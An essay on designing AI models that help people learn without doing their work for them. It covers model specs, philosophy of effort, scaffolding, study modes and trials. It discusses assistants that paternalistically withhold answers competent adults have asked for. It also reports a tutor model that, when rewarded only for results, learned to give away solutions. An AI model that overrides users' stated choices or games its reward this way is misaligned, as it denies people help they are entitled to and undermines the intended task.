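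OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec, announcing the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which presents five values behind it. One is human agency, which involves strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also added guidance on using memories and earlier conversations to work out what people want. An assistant that follows this guidance should presumably take the September conversation into account.

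The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that comes closest to the student's case. OpenAI writes that a model fails people if it optimises for immediate approval, but that it risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone really wants and puts its own judgement in place of theirs. OpenAI's solution is to have the model raise things the user may have overlooked. For example, if someone is about to send an angry email they might regret, the model can help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

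This rule about reflective endorsement is more exact than Anthropic's. An assistant that withheld the proof because it expected the student to be grateful in June would clearly break the rule. Anthropic's wording would give that assistant some defence, though the passages on autonomy count against withholding the proof.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec was more specific about learning. OpenAI told the model to assume by default that people's long-term goals include learning and self-improvement. If a conversation seemed to conflict with those goals, the model should briefly say so and then respect the person's decision. In one example, a user who has made saving for a home a priority asks for a resignation letter because he is quitting tomorrow. In the approved reply, the model mentions the savings before it drafts anything. Raising the conflict is fair when the user has stated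 the goal himself. Assuming that people in general want to learn is more doubtful, because that would include the man with the leaking pipe, although OpenAI let context override the assumption.

Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. He complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance on difficult cases. The midnight request would be a better example, because respecting the person's latest choice conflicts with supporting her growth.

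Both companies are describing what they want their models to do, which isn't evidence of what the models actually do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the models' present behaviour. Training can lag behind the spec or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. GPT-5.2 was among the models that helped too much in the experiment by Teo and colleagues, even though OpenAI had already asked its models to assume that people want to learn.

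### Is it paternalistic to hold back?

Suppose the student is twenty, remembers what she said in September, and wants the proof rather than a reminder or a hint. An assistant that gives her a hint anyway overrides her judgment of her own good on the basis of a few lines of text. Only she will sit the exam and bear any loss of marks. If she protests, the assistant can attribute the protest to the late hour, in which case nothing she says tonight could change its response. A human tutor might misjudge one student in this way, but a popular assistant could repeat the mistake with millions of people. It would also be acting on a view about the value of difficulty that philosophers still dispute.

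The burden would also fall unevenly. If assistants withheld help until people justified needing it, Jim would have to tell a machine about his arm, the chemist would have to explain that English is her second language, and a mother on night shifts would have to explain why she has only ten minutes. Healthy people with free evenings would have much less to disclose.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not enough to justify forcing them to do something. An assistant that declines to write a student's proof isn't forcing her to do anything, since she can try it herself or ask elsewhere. But if most assistants followed the same policy, she would have few other places to ask.

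Supporters of holding back can reply that giving the answer by default is also a choice somebody else has made for the student. Developers chose that default, or let it emerge from training, without asking students whether they wanted a solution or a hint when they pasted in a problem. OpenAI calls a default the model's "best guess" at what to do when people haven't stated a preference, so a default of giving finished answers may also be wrong about what a student wants.

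Defaults also have large effects. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Although anyone could opt out, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of staff hired shortly before the change, who had to sign up themselves. Students who don't say how they want to be helped will probably accept whatever kind of help the assistant gives first.

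Some wrong guesses about what a person wants are easier to undo than others. If an assistant gives a hint to someone who wanted the solution to a chess puzzle, they can type "just tell me" and lose five seconds. But someone who wanted to solve the puzzle can't forget the solution once they've seen it. So a hint is often the safer way to begin with puzzles and exercises. It isn't safer for the man with the leaking pipe, because water keeps spreading while he asks again.

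However, the reply that every default is a choice works only for people who haven't said what they want. Once the student has confirmed that she wants the proof, the assistant no longer needs to guess, and that reply gives it no reason to overrule her. The charge of paternalism therefore holds against assistants that refuse competent adults for their own good, but it has little force against an assistant that asks one question first or a study mode that people can switch off.

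### Effort when an AI could do the task at a word

A student who can get any proof by asking an AI makes things harder for herself whenever she looks for one alone. This can seem as pointless as washing clothes by hand when she has a washing machine.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants her ball in the hole and could carry it there, but the rules make her hit it with a club, which is much less efficient. She accepts the rules because without them she couldn't play golf. Suits imagines a utopia in which machines meet every need, and argues that the only thing left for people to do would be to play games.

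Thomas Hurka's "Games and the Good" (2006) explains why games might be worth playing. The rules make success difficult by ruling out the easy way, and Hurka thinks succeeding at difficult things is good. Players also choose the game partly because it is difficult, and Hurka holds that choosing a good activity for the feature that makes it good has further value. A ball in a hole is worth nothing in itself, so the value of golf lies entirely in the process.

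On Hurka's view, a student who finds a proof in a weekend loses nothing if a machine could have found it in a second. The machine may even add something, because she has chosen the proof for its difficulty, whereas many students who had no alternative struggled only because they had to.

Suits's account fits the novelist less well. A golfer who carried her ball would still get it into the same hole. But if the novelist wants to set down what she remembers of her father, an assistant's eleven chapters aren't a quicker way to the same book. Her obstacles are necessary to what she wants, so by Suits's definition she isn't playing a game, and she doesn't need a theory of games to justify the evenings she spends writing.

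Optional effort is also hard to keep up. A golfer's partners would object if she picked up the ball, but the student works alone. Nobody else enforces her rule, so she has to resist asking the AI for help all weekend. Tran and colleagues' programming students were familiar with this temptation.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how far such redundancy could go. The shallow form is losing one's job to a machine, while in the deep form even leisure activities lose their practical point. If a pill keeps everyone fit, nobody has to exercise for their health, and a machine that predicts people's tastes well enough can shop for them better than they can.

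Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People would have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoyed for their own sake. They could also create purposes artificially by adopting goals that only their own efforts can satisfy, as golfers do. Other people and shared traditions could give them other purposes. For example, if a friend wants a song that you wrote, a machine's song wouldn't meet that request, even if it were better.

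Chosen obstacles can't replace being needed, which Lederman also expected people to lose. Games do create needs of a kind. A Sunday football team with only one goalkeeper needs her to turn up, just as someone may want a particular friend to write a song. But the players could spend the morning some other way, and nobody would fall ill if they did. A nurse's patients didn't choose to be ill, and on most nights they would suffer without her. If a machine looked after them just as well, she could still nurse them as a difficult and absorbing pastime, if they agreed, but they would no longer depend on her.

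Suits saw this problem in his own utopia. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, he describes a vision in which some of the utopia's inhabitants come to feel that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. Those who build houses for the challenge persuade themselves that hand-built houses are more valuable than machine-built ones, and those who work on long-solved scientific problems persuade themselves that the problems still need solving. Eventually they turn other people against the machines and ban the machines. People would then need the builders again, but only because the ban had taken away an easier way to get a house.

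## Ways of helping that leave the person the part that matters

Machines can leave people something to build without being banned. If a woman wants to put up her own house, a machine could dig the foundations and deliver the timber, and leave the carpentry to her. To help like this, an assistant has to work out which step makes the result worth having for the person, and help only with the rest.

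*Process-Constituted Intelligence*, by researchers mostly based at Macquarie University in Sydney, argues that people form a skill by producing something, testing it and revising it, so an assistant should leave these steps to anyone who is still learning. The assistant can still supply the next question or a counterexample, or point out that a problem is ambiguous and leave the person to resolve it.

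The researchers divided their own work similarly. They write that the ideas came from their conversations and experience, while AI tools helped them draft and proofread the text and write the code for the figures. This division suits people who already know how to write papers, but a doctoral student still learning to would need to do more of the drafting. The researchers also note that some people consider writing part of thinking.

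Their criterion concerns skills, so it fits some achievements less well. A pilgrim on a marked route to Santiago has no problem to solve and nothing to revise, but she wants to walk every mile. An assistant could plan each day's stage and book every bed without taking away anything she cares about.

### The assistance dilemma

Even when the student should clearly find the proof herself, a tutor has to decide how much to tell her and how much to withhold so that she learns the most. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University called this the *assistance dilemma*. They drew on experiments with Cognitive Tutors, programs that follow students through algebra or geometry problems step by step and offer feedback and hints.

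Giving information saves time and can show a student a method she would never have found, but she may copy it without thinking. Withholding it makes her work out the answer, which helps her remember it, but she may also flounder, practise a mistake or give up. Koedinger and Aleven thought that theories of learning were not yet precise enough to predict the best balance. The best balance also changes as students improve. Beginners tend to learn a lot from worked examples, but the examples lose their advantage once a student can solve similar problems alone.

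### Asking first, and waiting for an attempt

The simplest design is for the AI to ask what the person wants, for example whether a student wants a proof or help finding one. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI asked people questions instead of just producing text for them to review. People spent longer writing and revising but felt more confident in the process.

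Asking people what they want doesn't work if they don't know. Some participants in Kewenig and colleagues' own experiment struggled to choose between goals such as being persuasive and appealing to emotion, because choosing took expertise. The novelist may not know whether she wants to have a book or to write one, but she can probably say whether she wants to be told what is wrong with a scene or how to fix it. Small questions like this are easier to answer, though they become tiresome if the assistant asks them every time.

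An assistant can also require the student to try before it helps. She then practises getting started, and the assistant can see where she is stuck. In one study that Kewenig and colleagues cite, students who had to come up with ideas before using a language model did no better at first, but they gained the most on a later task without it. In another, people who began a piece of work without free access to a language model thought more critically and remembered the material better, if they had enough time.

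A student can get around this rule by typing "I don't know". If the assistant accepts that, it has required nothing of the student. If it insists on something better, it will sometimes turn away a student who really has no idea how to begin.

### Hints, and support that fades

Graded hints reveal a little more each time the student asks. They may begin with a reminder of what the problem says and end with the answer. Some students who used Cognitive Tutors clicked quickly through the hints until they reached the answer.

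*Process-Constituted Intelligence* summarises a trial with 704 learners that suggests one remedy is to tell people how they have been using an assistant. Learners who got this feedback asked the assistant for the answer less often and later did better without it. Rewarding people for using less help had neither effect.

Prewritten hints also can't respond to a pupil's reasoning. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the trial in British schools, pupils who answered a question wrong got either a prewritten hint about that mistake or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person working alone or Google's LearnLM model supervised by a person.

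| | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The human tutors' lead over the hints shrank from about 26 percentage points on the question in front of the pupil to less than 5 on the next topic. Much of their help therefore applied only to that question. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

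Teaching by asking questions can fail when the questions go on too long. The supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often to adjust the pace before a pupil lost patience. One said LearnLM would ask pupils to explain an answer they had already got right, and they would reply, "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" In a small study that *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites, most people given a chatbot that taught by asking questions disengaged from it, and people given one that answered everything did better on an immediate test.

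*Scaffolding* is support that lets people do what they can't yet do alone and that the helper withdraws as they improve. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a study of a tutor helping small children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The gradual withdrawal is called *fading*. In 2002 Alexander Renkl and colleagues gave students a worked example with one step missing, then one with two steps missing, until the students were solving whole problems. These students did better on similar problems than students who alternated between complete examples and whole problems. In 2010 Ron Salden and colleagues found that fading in a geometry tutor worked better when its pace depended on how well each student understood the examples.

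Fading, which means gradually withdrawing help as a student improves, is difficult for a chat assistant because the assistant has to remember what she could do last week. It also has to find out what she can do alone, which is only possible if it sometimes withdraws help she might still need.

### Criticism and chores

An assistant can criticise a draft and leave the changes to the writer. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) tested this kind of help with students who practised with an AI simulation over five weeks. After each session, the researchers randomly varied whether students got AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on individual lines.

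Students who got no feedback and reflected on the whole session rated its usefulness at about 4.6 out of 7. Feedback alone raised this by 0.05 points, but feedback combined with reflection on individual lines raised it by 1.29. Feedback therefore seems more useful when people have to apply it to particular things they said. But students rated only 91 of the 171 practice sessions, and their ratings don't show whether they became more skilled.

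People may learn more from a good example than from criticism. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them excellent AI-written ones. They made less effort during practice, but later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. The novelist could also learn from an AI-written scene. If it came from a different story, it wouldn't replace one she wanted to write.

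Criticism can also turn into writing. If an assistant tells a writer to cut her second paragraph and have the father call on Sunday, it has in effect written the scene for her.

The least intrusive design has the assistant take over only incidental chores, such as formatting references or checking that a character's eyes stay the same colour. However, some chores keep people in contact with their material, as the historian in the earlier example would discover if she copied out the letters herself. An assistant can reduce the risk of removing that contact by offering to do a chore and letting the person decide whether to do it themselves.

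### Study modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. It combines several of these designs by asking guiding questions suited to the student's level, helping step by step and checking understanding. According to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), OpenAI wanted students to "learn something — not just finish something".

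According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, ChatGPT's study mode ran on written instructions to the existing model, which made it easy to improve but caused some mistakes and inconsistent behaviour. OpenAI planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, Furze (2025) describes playing a bored student who asked what the point was. ChatGPT praised him for asking such a deep question. Furze thought a study tool sometimes needed to make things harder for the student.

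In August 2026, OpenAI added study mode to a version of ChatGPT for teenagers (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can direct them to study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also choose hours when study mode is on by default, so a student can decide in advance how she wants to work.

Google's counterpart is Guided Learning, a free mode in its Gemini assistant. When the mode launched in August 2025, *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) compared it with regular Gemini on the same physics problem. Gemini gave all the information at once, while Guided Learning began to work through it in steps. Tech & Learning's *Gemini’s Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*, updated in July 2026, calls the mode one of the best AI tutors its reviewer has used.

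VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features* reports that Anthropic first offered a learning mode to universities in April 2025, then opened it to all Claude users through a menu of styles. Anthropic's education lead, Drew Bent, said the idea came from university students who kept mentioning "brain rot", according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, a version of the mode prompts users to write five to ten lines themselves, according to Dataconomy. They still produce some of the code, but the value of doing so depends on which lines they get, since ten lines of routine setup would teach them very little.

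*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports OpenAI's trial of ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Some were offered study mode, and the others used ordinary web search and YouTube with AI summaries switched off. Students offered study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience there was no clear difference, though technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The trial suggests that study mode can be better than no AI, but it doesn't show whether study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT, because no group used that.

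*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports Google's largest published test of Guided Learning, conducted with the organisation Fab AI in Sierra Leone. The study followed 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Guided Learning in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, and the others had ordinary lessons. The Guided Learning classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

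Only 2 per cent of Gemini's messages contained direct solutions, and students seldom tried to get them. But these students worked in pairs during lessons that a teacher had planned and led. A student working alone has more reason to ask for the answer, and no partner or teacher there to object.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The estimated benefit was about 0.2 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation higher a student started, so a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation and reading ability were among the obstacles for weaker students.

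A longer trial, cited in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, was less encouraging. It tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education organisation Khan Academy that is designed to coach students without giving them answers. Over two years in schools, Khanmigo produced only small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software. The researchers concluded that designing a tutor to coach students doesn't ensure that students engage with it.

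### Training a tutor not to give the answer away

Instructions can make a model hold back, but developers can also change what they reward during training. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor another model that played the student. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem several times. A language model also judged whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had helped suitably.

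The tutor's reward was

r = s + λ(p − 1)

Here s is the share of the student's final attempts that were correct, p is 1 if every judgement was favourable and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. A tutor therefore scored s if every judgement was favourable and s − λ if any was not.

Suppose the student always succeeds after the tutor gives away the answer, but only 60 per cent of the time after a good hint. If success scores 1 and λ is the penalty for giving away the answer, then giving the answer scores 1 − λ and hinting scores 0.6 on average, so hinting is better only if λ is more than 0.4. This is a simple history-sensitive objective, because the score depends on how the student reached the answer as well as on whether they succeeded.

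The table shows how the tutors did on 500 new problems. The first column of figures shows how much the student's success rate rose from before the conversation to after it.

| Tutor | Rise in success, percentage points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
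| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The second row is good evidence that an assistant rewarded only for results will take over the task. Without a penalty for giving the solution away, training tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor did so. A moderate penalty removed most of these cases and kept most of the improvement in the student's answers.

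But the simulated student answered the same problem with the conversation still available to it, so a hint that nearly stated the answer could score well without teaching anything. The student model also doesn't get bored, and because it doesn't change between conversations, it can't show what a person would remember next week.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also measured teaching quality automatically, and the two LearnLM models scored highest, so LearnLM's low figure for success doesn't prove that it is a poor tutor. LearnLM is a family of models that Google trained for teaching with a mixture of synthetic data and data collected from people. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini.

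### Planning before the AI writes

In office work, people often let an AI write the whole text and do only the planning themselves. Kewenig and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, tested whether an assistant could get people to plan properly. They asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about launching hybrid work at a large company.

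For the first brief, 153 people had a *metacognitive scaffold*, the researchers' term for support in thinking about one's own work. After their opening request, a panel prompted them to specify their message, their reader and what they wanted the reader to do. Another panel then showed them ways to analyse the problem and organise the brief, and the AI wrote a draft only after that. The other 144 people had the same chat window and editable document without the panels. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

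People who had used the panels wrote slightly better briefs both times. On a scale from 1 to 4, an AI judge scored their first briefs 0.09 points higher (0.29 standard deviations) and their second 0.07 points higher (0.21 standard deviations). Human raters, who read 107 of the briefs, found larger differences of about 0.44 points in both tasks. People who had used the panels also gave the AI clearer instructions in the second task.

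Three days later, the researchers asked people what they had written about. Among those who had used the panels, 65 per cent could name the topic of the first brief and 54 per cent the topic of the second, compared with 46 and 38 per cent of the others. Only 159 people answered, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Naming a topic is also an easy test, yet most people without the panels failed it.

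The panels also had drawbacks. People spent 28 minutes on the first brief with the panels and 16 without them. With the panels, they found the work more demanding, felt less in control, and rated the AI as less helpful by about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

In the second task, 119 of the 297 people (40 per cent) copied a large part of the task's text into a prompt, although the best briefs could win a bonus. Of those 119, 56 had used the panels earlier and 63 had not. Kewenig and colleagues treat this copying as handing over the planning as well as the writing. That is probably true of many of the 119, but the count also includes anyone who pasted in the text and then added careful instructions, so it may overstate how many people handed over both.

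### A proof and a story at four levels of help

Suppose a student has to prove that if AB is a diameter of a circle and C is another point on the circle, the angle ACB is a right angle. The proof depends on drawing an extra line from the centre, O, to C. Suppose also that a man is writing a short story about two sisters, Ruth and Jean, who are clearing their late mother's house, and he can't work out how to end their quarrel over the piano. The table shows what an assistant could tell the student and the writer.

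| Level | The proof | The story |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A question | "Mark the centre on your diagram. Which lengths do you know are equal?" | "What does Ruth want from Jean by the end of the afternoon?" |
| 2. A pointer | "You haven't used the fact that C is on the circle. What line could you add that would use it?" | "Ruth insists three times that she doesn't care about the piano. Is the reader supposed to believe her?" |
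| 3. The key step | "Draw OC. You now have two isosceles triangles. What can you work out about their angles?" | "Ruth could win the piano and then admit that she has nowhere to put it." |
| 4. The whole thing | "Draw OC. OA, OB and OC are equal, so angle OAC equals angle OCA; call each *a*. Likewise, angles OBC and OCB are equal; call each *b*. The angles of triangle ABC are *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, so 2*a* + 2*b* = 180°. Angle ACB is *a* + *b*, which is 90°." | "Ruth closed the lid. 'It's mine, then,' she said, and they both looked at the door, which was four inches too narrow." |

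At level 3 the student still has work to do, but she can no longer find the line herself. That may be a good exchange if she wants to learn and has been stuck for half an hour. The assistant can then check what she has learned by asking her to prove that opposite angles add up to 180° in a four-sided figure whose corners lie on a circle, with the centre inside the figure. This proof also begins with lines from the centre, so if she thinks of drawing them, the help has probably taught her something she can use again.

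The writer loses more at level 3, even though he would still write every word. The student's hints lead to a known result, but the story has no correct ending, so a suggested one replaces an ending the writer might have invented. If he wants the story to be his own, the assistant should normally stop at level 2, though it can freely tell him that the piano is an upright on page two and a grand on page six. If he only needs something to read aloud at a party tonight, level 4 may suit him well.

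In both cases the assistant could warn people before it moves up a level, for example by telling the student that the next hint will reveal the extra line. She could then decide whether she wants it.

### How to tell whether a design worked

The best measure of learning is how well someone solves a new problem without help some time later. In the experiment with student programmers described earlier, students who had ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on the programming tasks, against 69 per cent for those using web search, but they remembered less afterwards (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Reduces Student Coding Retention*, 2026).

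The researchers also asked students how much of the submitted code was their own. Those with ChatGPT said 45 per cent on average, compared with 81 per cent for the others. These answers measure the sense of ownership, but people can misjudge what they contributed. Kewenig and colleagues cite an analysis of chat logs suggesting that people overestimate their part in shaping a task's goals. A developer who cares about achievement should therefore also check the record to see who supplied the key step.

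Another test is whether people continue with the activity. The novelist might finish her book with an assistant's help and start another, or she might never write again. OpenAI is studying nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months, and its new measures include persistence and motivation as well as recall. Many of these measures come from students' conversations with ChatGPT. But a student who uses ChatGPT every evening may be absorbed in mathematics or unable to start a problem without help, so developers also need to know what she does outside those conversations.

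Anyone testing such a feature should also find out how many people switch it off or get the answer from another assistant. Suppose a study mode raises exam scores by 10 marks for the 40 per cent of students who keep using it. The other 60 per cent become frustrated, copy answers from elsewhere and lose 5 marks. The average gain is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 mark, but a study that counted only the students who kept using it would show a gain of 10. OpenAI avoided this mistake in its trial by comparing everyone offered study mode, however much they used it, with everyone who wasn't.

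Switching a study mode off isn't always a sign of failure. A student who understands the topic may only want to check a formula, and another may have decided that the course doesn't matter to her. Developers can learn more by asking people why they switched it off and checking how they do later without AI.
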